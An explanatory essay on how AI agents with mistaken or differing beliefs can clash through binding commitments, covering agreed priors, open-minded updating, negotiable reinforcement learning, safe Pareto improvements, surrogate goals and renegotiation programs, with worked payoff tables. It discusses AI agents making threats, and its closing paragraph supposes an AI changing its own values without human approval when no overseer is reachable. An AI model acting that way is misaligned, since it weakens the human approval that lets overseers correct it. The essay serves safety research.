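A cleaner test would use copies of a single model, give them different expectations, and let them make binding commitments. The demand game is suitable because locking is binding and we know the belief at which it stops being worthwhile. The experiment could work like this:

1. The researcher invents two negotiators, A and B, and makes two versions of the model. One version trains on records in which A locks and B yields. The other trains on records in which B locks and A yields.
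2. Each version then plays against a machine that locks with a stated probability. An agent that cares only about its payoff should lock when that probability is 10% and stay flexible when it is 30%. If both versions do this equally reliably, the training has probably not changed their goals or their ability to calculate.
3. The researcher asks fresh copies of each version how likely A and B are to lock, to check that the training produced the intended beliefs.
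4. The agents play the game as A and B. In some pairs, both agents come from the same version and agree about who will lock. In the other pairs, they come from different versions.

Each version plays each role equally often, so the two groups of pairs contain the same agents with the same beliefs and differ only in how the agents are paired. When the agents come from different versions, half the pairs have two agents that both expect to lock, and the other half have two that both expect to yield.

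| | Both lock, if agents always follow their beliefs | Both lock, if agents follow them 90% of the time | Average payoff at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same version** | 0% | 9% | 4.55 |
| **Different versions** | 50% | 41% | 2.95 |

The 90% column shows how the design separates the effect of different beliefs from the effect of error. Agents that sometimes choose the wrong action will clash 9% of the time even when they agree about who should lock. Pairing agents with different beliefs adds another 32 percentage points. With a hundred pairs in each group, a difference that large would be easy to see.

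A second round would distinguish different priors from private information. The researcher would show every agent both sets of records and explain how both versions were trained. If the clashes fell to the rate for agents from the same version, shared information would have removed the original difference. If the clashes continued, the agents would be acting as if they had different priors. This round would also test whether agents respond to learning where their priors came from, as Hanson thinks they should.

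In a third round, either agent could withdraw its demand after seeing the other's. If pairs from different versions then usually reached a deal, their disagreement would have led to failure only because the commitments were binding. If they still failed, the cause would be something else, perhaps that each agent was waiting for the other to withdraw first.

Finally, the researcher could vary how strongly the records favor A or B to find out how far apart beliefs must be before clashes become common. Before letting their agents negotiate with another company's over anything important, developers could then measure the gap between the two sides' beliefs and estimate how often the agents would clash.

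## Whether commitments can be made safe against mistaken beliefs

If a developer finds a dangerous gap between two agents' beliefs, the most direct remedy is to close it before the agents meet.

### Agreeing on a prior in advance

For the most dangerous encounters, Clifton proposes that developers agree, before release, on a rule that turns the evidence both agents can see into a single probability. They could build their agents differently, but they would have to agree on a loss function, a formula that scores how badly a probability fits the data. Both agents would then use the probability with the lowest score.

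In Clifton's threat example, the agents need a probability that the Threatener will carry out its threat. Suppose both can see a record of 20 refused threats, 3 of which the threateners carried out. A common loss function, the sum of squared errors, is 3(1 − p)² + 17p² for a probability p, which is lowest when p is 3/20, or 15%. Because 15% is below the Target's threshold of 20%, both agents know the Target would refuse, so the Threatener makes no threat, even if the 15% is inaccurate.

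Averaging the two agents' reported beliefs would give both a reason to misreport them. The Target benefits from a low figure, because it discourages threats, and the Threatener benefits from a high one. If the Target reported 0% and the Threatener 100%, the average would be 50% regardless of what they believed. A rule based on a shared record avoids this problem because it doesn't use the agents' reports.

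The rule is least reliable when there are few past cases. If threateners had carried out neither of two refused threats, the squared-error rule would give a probability of zero, which is far too confident. Developers would want to correct for small samples, but the two priors in Morris's example of the traders would give corrected figures of 1/4 and 1/6, which are on opposite sides of the Target's threshold. Choosing a correction therefore means choosing a prior, and a developer who expected its agent to make threats would prefer 1/4. Developers would also have to agree on which past cases are similar enough to count. They would have to bargain over both choices, but they would do so before release, when they may not know whether their agents will make or receive threats and when failing to agree does no immediate harm.

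Clifton left open how an agent would decide, in a particular encounter, to use an agreed prior instead of its own beliefs. A Threatener that thinks it may well have misjudged the Target has a reason to use the agreed prior. An overconfident Threatener sees less reason to, even though it needs the prior more, so developers would probably have to make using the prior mandatory.

### Revising a prior after thinking of something new

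Developers can't agree on probabilities for possibilities that none of them has thought of. An agent may also commit before it has thought of everything that matters, such as a rival's unfamiliar idea of fairness. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because it only moves probability between hypotheses the agent already has.

Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent closed-minded if it ignores a new possibility and keeps to its original plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of the possibility at the start. It then switches to the policy that would have been best under that prior, as far as its past actions still allow.

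They leave open how the agent should choose the new prior. A popular idea among philosophers is to keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same, but this doesn't determine the new hypothesis's probability. Critics add that discovering a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones.

In the game of Chicken, always daring is the best policy if the prior probability of a crazy opponent, one who dares regardless, is below 1/10. Suppose an agent has never thought of crazy opponents, so it plans always to dare and expects every opponent to swerve. When its opponent dares, the agent realizes that crazy opponents exist and decides that it should have given them a prior of 0.2.

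| What the agent does after thinking of crazy opponents | Result against a normal opponent | Result against a crazy opponent | Average under the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revises its plan and swerves** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Keeps daring** | 0 | −10 | −2 |

Swerving is the better policy under the revised prior. But a normal opponent that predicts this will dare to make the agent think of crazy opponents and back down. The agent then loses 1 to an opponent that would have swerved if the agent had been closed-minded. The agent can avoid this only by continuing to dare, but then it crashes into every crazy opponent and does worse on average. So no policy is both optimal under the revised prior and safe from exploitation, though daring would have been both if the agent had settled on a prior of 0.05.

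Macé and colleagues define one version of open-mindedness that is always optimal under the revised prior and another that gives up optimality when revising would let others exploit the agent. They prefer the first. If the agent really believes its new prior, occasional exploitation is worth accepting to avoid crashes that would harm it more.

Open-mindedness could help agents like Kokotajlo's two AIs, which committed to different standards of fairness. On discovering the other's standard, each could ask what it would have committed to if it had known about that standard earlier. But a rival could invent a standard to extract concessions. Two open-minded agents could also give a newly discovered possibility different priors, so open-mindedness helps with possibilities they hadn't considered but doesn't resolve disagreements about how likely those possibilities are. An open-minded agent might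 also decide to become closed-minded, for example because rivals can predict a fixed policy more easily and so take it more seriously.

### Contracts that use the disagreement

Two parties could avoid a clash by building a single agent to act for both. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how such an agent must behave for its policy to be efficient. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one party, judged by that party's beliefs, without being worse for the other, judged by the other's.

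Every efficient policy maximizes

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

where Uᵢ is party i's utility, Eᵢ is an average calculated with party i's own beliefs, and the weights w₁ and w₂ come from bargaining at the start. When the parties share the same beliefs, this reduces to an older result of Harsanyi's, in which the agent adds up the parties' utilities with fixed weights. When their beliefs differ, the agent has to adjust the weights as it learns. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what it observed.

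Suppose two companies build an agent that will divide a profit of 10 between them after a test of a new technology. Company A thinks the test has an 80% chance of success, company B thinks the chance is 20%, and the agent starts by giving the two companies equal weight.

| Result of the test | A's new weight | B's new weight | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Success** | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
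| **Failure** | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 | 10 |

If the companies care only about the average amount they receive, the efficient agent gives everything to the one that predicted better. Each company expects 8 from this, compared with 5 from an even split. More cautious companies would prefer a smaller bet. With logarithmic utility, for example, the better predictor gets 8 and the other gets 2, and each company values this bet as much as a guaranteed payment of about 6.1.

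In the proof, Critch treats the shared agent as one that doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In each world, a different party's beliefs are correct and only that party's goals matter. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the world that better predicts the agent's observations. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the paper, notes that earlier work on agents with several objectives had not considered parties who disagree about the facts.

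A difference in beliefs makes this deal more attractive to both sides. In the demand game, an agent that is 90% sure its rival will yield expects 5.4 from locking in a demand for 6, so it would do better to sign a contract from which it expects 8. But the contract only works if the agents disagree about something they will observe, such as the result of a test. They can't easily bet on which of them would yield, because once they have signed, neither has to yield.

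Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which he calls critical. Without this assumption, each party might learn something from the other's eagerness to bet, as in the no-trade theorem. They must also agree on the starting weights, which is the original bargaining problem in another form. And the contract has to hold after one side has lost its bets. If A gives each of ten events a 60% chance, B gives each 40%, and all ten happen, A's weight grows about 58 times relative to B's. An agent that B paid for would then hardly serve B, so B would have a strong reason to back out if it could.

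### Making a clash less costly

Some proposals change what happens when agents make incompatible demands, rather than prevent the demands. One is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. Because an SPI leaves nobody worse off, the parties don't have to agree on what is fair.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives simulated conflict as an example. The agents bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the earlier example of a territory worth 10, each state was 80% sure of winning and expected 7 from war, after subtracting 1 for the damage. Each would expect 8 from a simulation, provided it believed the simulation was as likely to favor it as a real war. The states would not have to agree about who would win,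 as they would if they used a lottery that matched each state's chance of winning, since no lottery can give both of them an 80% chance.

DiGiovanni's other main example is a surrogate goal. A developer builds its agent to respond to threats against something worthless, such as a digital token, the same way it would respond to threats against something its principal values. If the token is slightly easier to attack, a Threatener will threaten the token instead. The agents can still misjudge each other, so the Threatener may carry out its threat. But in Clifton's example, the Target's principal would lose a worthless token rather than suffer a loss of 10.

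Others must be able to check that an agent will keep to such an arrangement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that outsiders can check only after the fact, as a court does with a contract. In one example, the players agree to settle a dispute through a "token" copy of their game, in which an outcome originally worth v to a player is worth 0.6v + 2, so 0 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 4.4. The rescaling doesn't affect which choice is best, so we can expect each player to choose the token version of whatever it would have chosen in the original game. Every outcome in the example improves, even if mistaken beliefs led to it.

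### Programs that read each other and still clash

These examples don't show whether each agent would choose to take part in an SPI, given its own beliefs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) addresses this question for program games. In these games, each player submits a program that can read the other's and respond to it, as Alice and Bob did earlier. The players submit their programs at the same time.

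The paper uses subjective equilibrium, an idea from Kalai and Lehrer, instead of Nash equilibrium. Let βᵢ be player i's beliefs about which program the other player will submit. The programs and beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each player i's program maximizes i's expected payoff under βᵢ. The beliefs may be wrong and don't have to come from a common prior.

In the Scheduling Game, two principals each have an AI assistant, and the assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. If they choose different times, there is no meeting.

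| | Second agent picks slot 1 | Second agent picks slot 2 | Second agent picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A rigid program always picks its own side's favorite slot. An accommodating program picks the other side's favorite if the other program is rigid, and otherwise picks its own side's favorite.

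If the first agent submits the rigid program, it gets 3 against an accommodating program and 0 against a rigid one. With any other program, it gets at most 1 against either, and always picking slot 2 guarantees it 1. If the first agent believes with probability c that the second agent is accommodating, it expects 3c from the rigid program, which is its best choice whenever c is above 1/3.

If each agent is 90% sure that the other will be accommodating, each expects a payoff of 2.7 from the rigid program. Both submit it, one picks slot 1 and the other picks slot 2, and both get nothing. The ability to read code doesn't prevent this, because each agent had to choose its program before seeing the other's, and a rigid program picks the same slot whatever the other program's code is.

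### The renegotiation program

A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever the agent would have submitted anyway. It also contains a renegotiation function, which replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both sides. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program.
2. If so, it works out the default outcome, which is what the two default programs would do against each other.
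3. It looks up what each side's renegotiation function would replace that outcome with, and checks whether the replacements match.
4. If they match, it plays its part in the replacement.
5. If they don't match, it plays its part in the default outcome.
6. If the other program isn't a renegotiation program, it runs its default program.

In the Scheduling Game, suppose both agents put their rigid programs inside renegotiation programs whose functions replace any failed meeting with slot 3. Each program detects that the other is a renegotiation program, that their defaults would clash, and that their replacements match, so it picks slot 3. Both agents get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. An agent that meets a program that gives way still gets its payoff of 3, as long as that program responds to the renegotiation program as it did to the rigid one.

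This last condition is an assumption, which DiGiovanni and colleagues state as certainty that others won't punish renegotiation. If two programs don't end up renegotiating, each must respond to the other exactly as it would have responded to the other's default. The accommodating program would break this rule if its code gave way only to a program whose text is exactly "always pick slot 1". It wouldn't give way to a renegotiation program with that rule as its default, and the first agent would get 0 instead of 3. To meet the condition, the accommodating program would have to identify the default within the renegotiation program and respond to that.

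The assumption is plausible because neither side gains from such a punishment. The second agent also loses, getting 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by giving way. But the agents could still be wrong to rely on the assumption, because careless design can do the same damage as deliberate punishment.

With the assumption in place, an agent can compare a renegotiation program with its default against each program that it thinks the other might submit:

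- If the other doesn't renegotiate, the result is the same as before.
- If the other renegotiates but wants a different replacement, both play their defaults and the result is again the same.
- If the replacements match, the result is at least as good as before.

Renegotiation is therefore never worse, so the agent doesn't need to know how likely each case is, and the agents don't need a common prior. An agent that is 90% sure its rival will give way thinks renegotiation will matter at most one time in ten, but it loses nothing by preparing for a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an agent renegotiates when it expects to do equally well either way.

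### What each side is guaranteed

Agents could still disagree about the replacement. If, after a clash, the first agent wanted slot 1 and the second wanted slot 2, they would play their defaults and get nothing. They would thus face the original bargaining problem again, this time over which SPI to use.

To reduce this problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of replacement outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The agents need to use the same rule, but choosing one gives them nothing new to bargain over, because they can get the same results under any rule by changing their sets.

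Under the paper's guarantee, each side gets at least its worst efficient payoff, which is the lowest payoff it gets in any outcome that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each agent's worst efficient payoff is 1, which the first agent gets from slot 2 and the second from slot 1. Each agent is therefore guaranteed at least the payoff it would get by giving way completely.

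The programs reach this guarantee by accepting a particular range of replacements after a clash. (Payoffs between 1 and 3 come from lotteries between slots.)

| | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent accepts** | anything from 1 to 3 | exactly 1 |
| **Second agent accepts** | exactly 1 | anything from 1 to 3 |
| **Both accept** | 1 | 1 |

The first agent offers the second no more than the second could have got by giving way, so the offer isn't meant to reward holding out. The first agent also gives up nothing it could have hoped for. If the second agent would have accepted slot 1 after a clash, that outcome is still in both sets.

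An agent's set also has to depend on the other agent's program. Suppose the two sets already overlap at an outcome worth 2 to the first agent and 0.8 to the second. If the first agent adds an outcome worth 1 to each, the selection rule might pick that instead, leaving the first agent worse off. So against each program, the first agent adds only outcomes that are at least as good for it as what it would get without adding them.

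The economist Matthew Rabin had derived the same minimum for players who talk before a game and know each other's strategies. He also showed that players can end up below this minimum if they know only that everyone is rational. DiGiovanni and colleagues derive the minimum for agents with mistaken beliefs, though these agents need stronger powers of commitment.

The guarantee's value depends on the game. In the demand game, with a demand for 6, each agent's worst efficient payoff is 4. After a clash, both could get 4 by throwing away 2 units and splitting the rest. With a demand for 8, the guarantee is only 2. If either agent could demand everything, the guarantee would be zero, which the agents already get when they clash. It would still help if a clash left them with less than zero, as a war might. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of mutually assured destruction in *Individually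 incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they avoid that outcome.

### Why the guarantee goes no further

Two agents that fall back on slot 3 get 1 each. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each an average of 2, but mistaken beliefs can stop them from making this further improvement.

Suppose the first agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the second will accept slot 1 after a clash, provided the second expects nothing better. If the first agent offers the second a payoff of no more than 1, it expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 for itself. If it also accepts the coin toss, the second agent has a reason to refuse slot 1 and wait for the toss, which is worth only 2 to the first, so the first agent leaves the toss out. If the second agent has the mirror-image beliefs, it does the same, and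 they get 1 each.

More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider agents that renegotiate many times and must improve the outcome a little in every round. Each may believe that the other will offer it nearly everything by the final round, so each concedes as little as possible until then. The outcome improves every round but can end barely above the guarantee. Agents with different priors can therefore lose much of what they could have gained, even when renegotiation prevents the worst result.

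### A cushion can encourage higher demands

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes everyone better off if the agents keep their original strategies. But an agent that expects a clash to do less damage may demand more, much as people with insurance may take more risks.

In the demand game, an agent should normally lock in a demand for 6 only if it puts the chance q that its rival locks below 1/5. Suppose that renegotiation gives each agent 4 after a clash. Locking is now worth 6(1 − q) + 4q = 6 − 2q, while staying flexible is still worth 5 − q. Locking is better whenever q is below 1, so an agent should lock if it has any doubt that its rival will.

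We can apply this to the four groups of agents from the earlier comparison of beliefs:

| Probability each agent gives to the other locking | Average payoff without renegotiation | With renegotiation, if demands stay the same | With renegotiation, if agents adjust their demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.6 | 4.44 | 4.89 | 4 |
| Always 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 (chance 2/3) or 0.3 (chance 1/3) | 2.78 | 4.56 | 4 |

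If demands stay the same, no group does worse. If the agents adjust their demands, the overconfident groups still gain, but the cautious ones lose because they start to clash.

DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its rival had refused to take part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as if it had known beforehand that its rival would refuse. The agents in the last column meet the first condition, because they submit their programs without seeing whether the other will take part. They may fail the second, because a cautious agent would have stayed flexible if it had known that the SPI would not reduce the harm from conflict.

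In the 2025 paper's setting, each agent prefers the SPI if participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs hold. Whether agents should also insist on foreknowledge independence is an open question. Foreknowledge independence would be harder to arrange, because developers would have to keep the prospect of renegotiation from influencing any earlier decision about how hard their agents bargain.

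### The assumptions still open

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026, after a February workshop on how AI companies could make SPIs more likely. The agenda lists three assumptions behind the 2025 results that researchers still need to relax or understand better.

The first assumption, which matters most for commitment races, is that agents commit simultaneously. An agent that can announce its program early may influence what its rival submits, which changes the incentives. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneity, but the group has not yet checked this precisely.

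The second concerns what agents believe about punishment. The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a flaw here in the 2025 design, in which the first agent offers the fallback of 1 each to any agent that renegotiates. A second agent that would have accepted slot 1 after a clash, and received 1, can instead refuse it in the hope of something better and lose nothing, because the fallback also gives it 1. The first agent would then get 1 instead of 3, so it can't be certain that its offer is safe. DiGiovanni thinks the first agent could offer the fallback only if the second doesn't bargain harder because of it, but has yet to confirm formally that this works.

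Agents may also respond to crude information, such as whether a rival uses SPIs at all, because they fear that using more detailed information would let the rival exploit them. An agent that refused to use SPIs could then bargain harder against every agent that used them.

The third assumption is that each agent can verify how the other's program *would have* responded to different programs. Without this, an agent can't rule out that its rival is demanding more because the cushion exists. Such verification is much easier for a short program than for a large neural network. Surrogate goals might avoid the difficulty, since a rival would only need to verify that the agent's goals had changed. But they may work only if the agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

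The 2025 paper also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, though they can be wrong about which program the other will submit. The paper expects that an extension to private information is possible, using programs that disclose information only under agreed conditions.

One reader of the agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work out such methods themselves, and how tests on current models could be relevant to them. DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AIs would probably use SPIs by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. AIs that are skilled at other tasks may not reason carefully about new ways to bargain, and they or their developers might mistakenly rule out SPIs before anyone has thought the matter through. DiGiovanni also says that AI safety researchers commonly study current models to prepare for more dangerous ones.

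The point about early mistakes is the stronger part of this reply, because it applies however capable the AI later becomes. An agent that has bound itself to an unconditional demand can't use a better method it discovers afterwards. Developers could cause the same problem with a sensible precaution. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that may never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach anyone, though developers would then have to trust the AI to judge when that was true.
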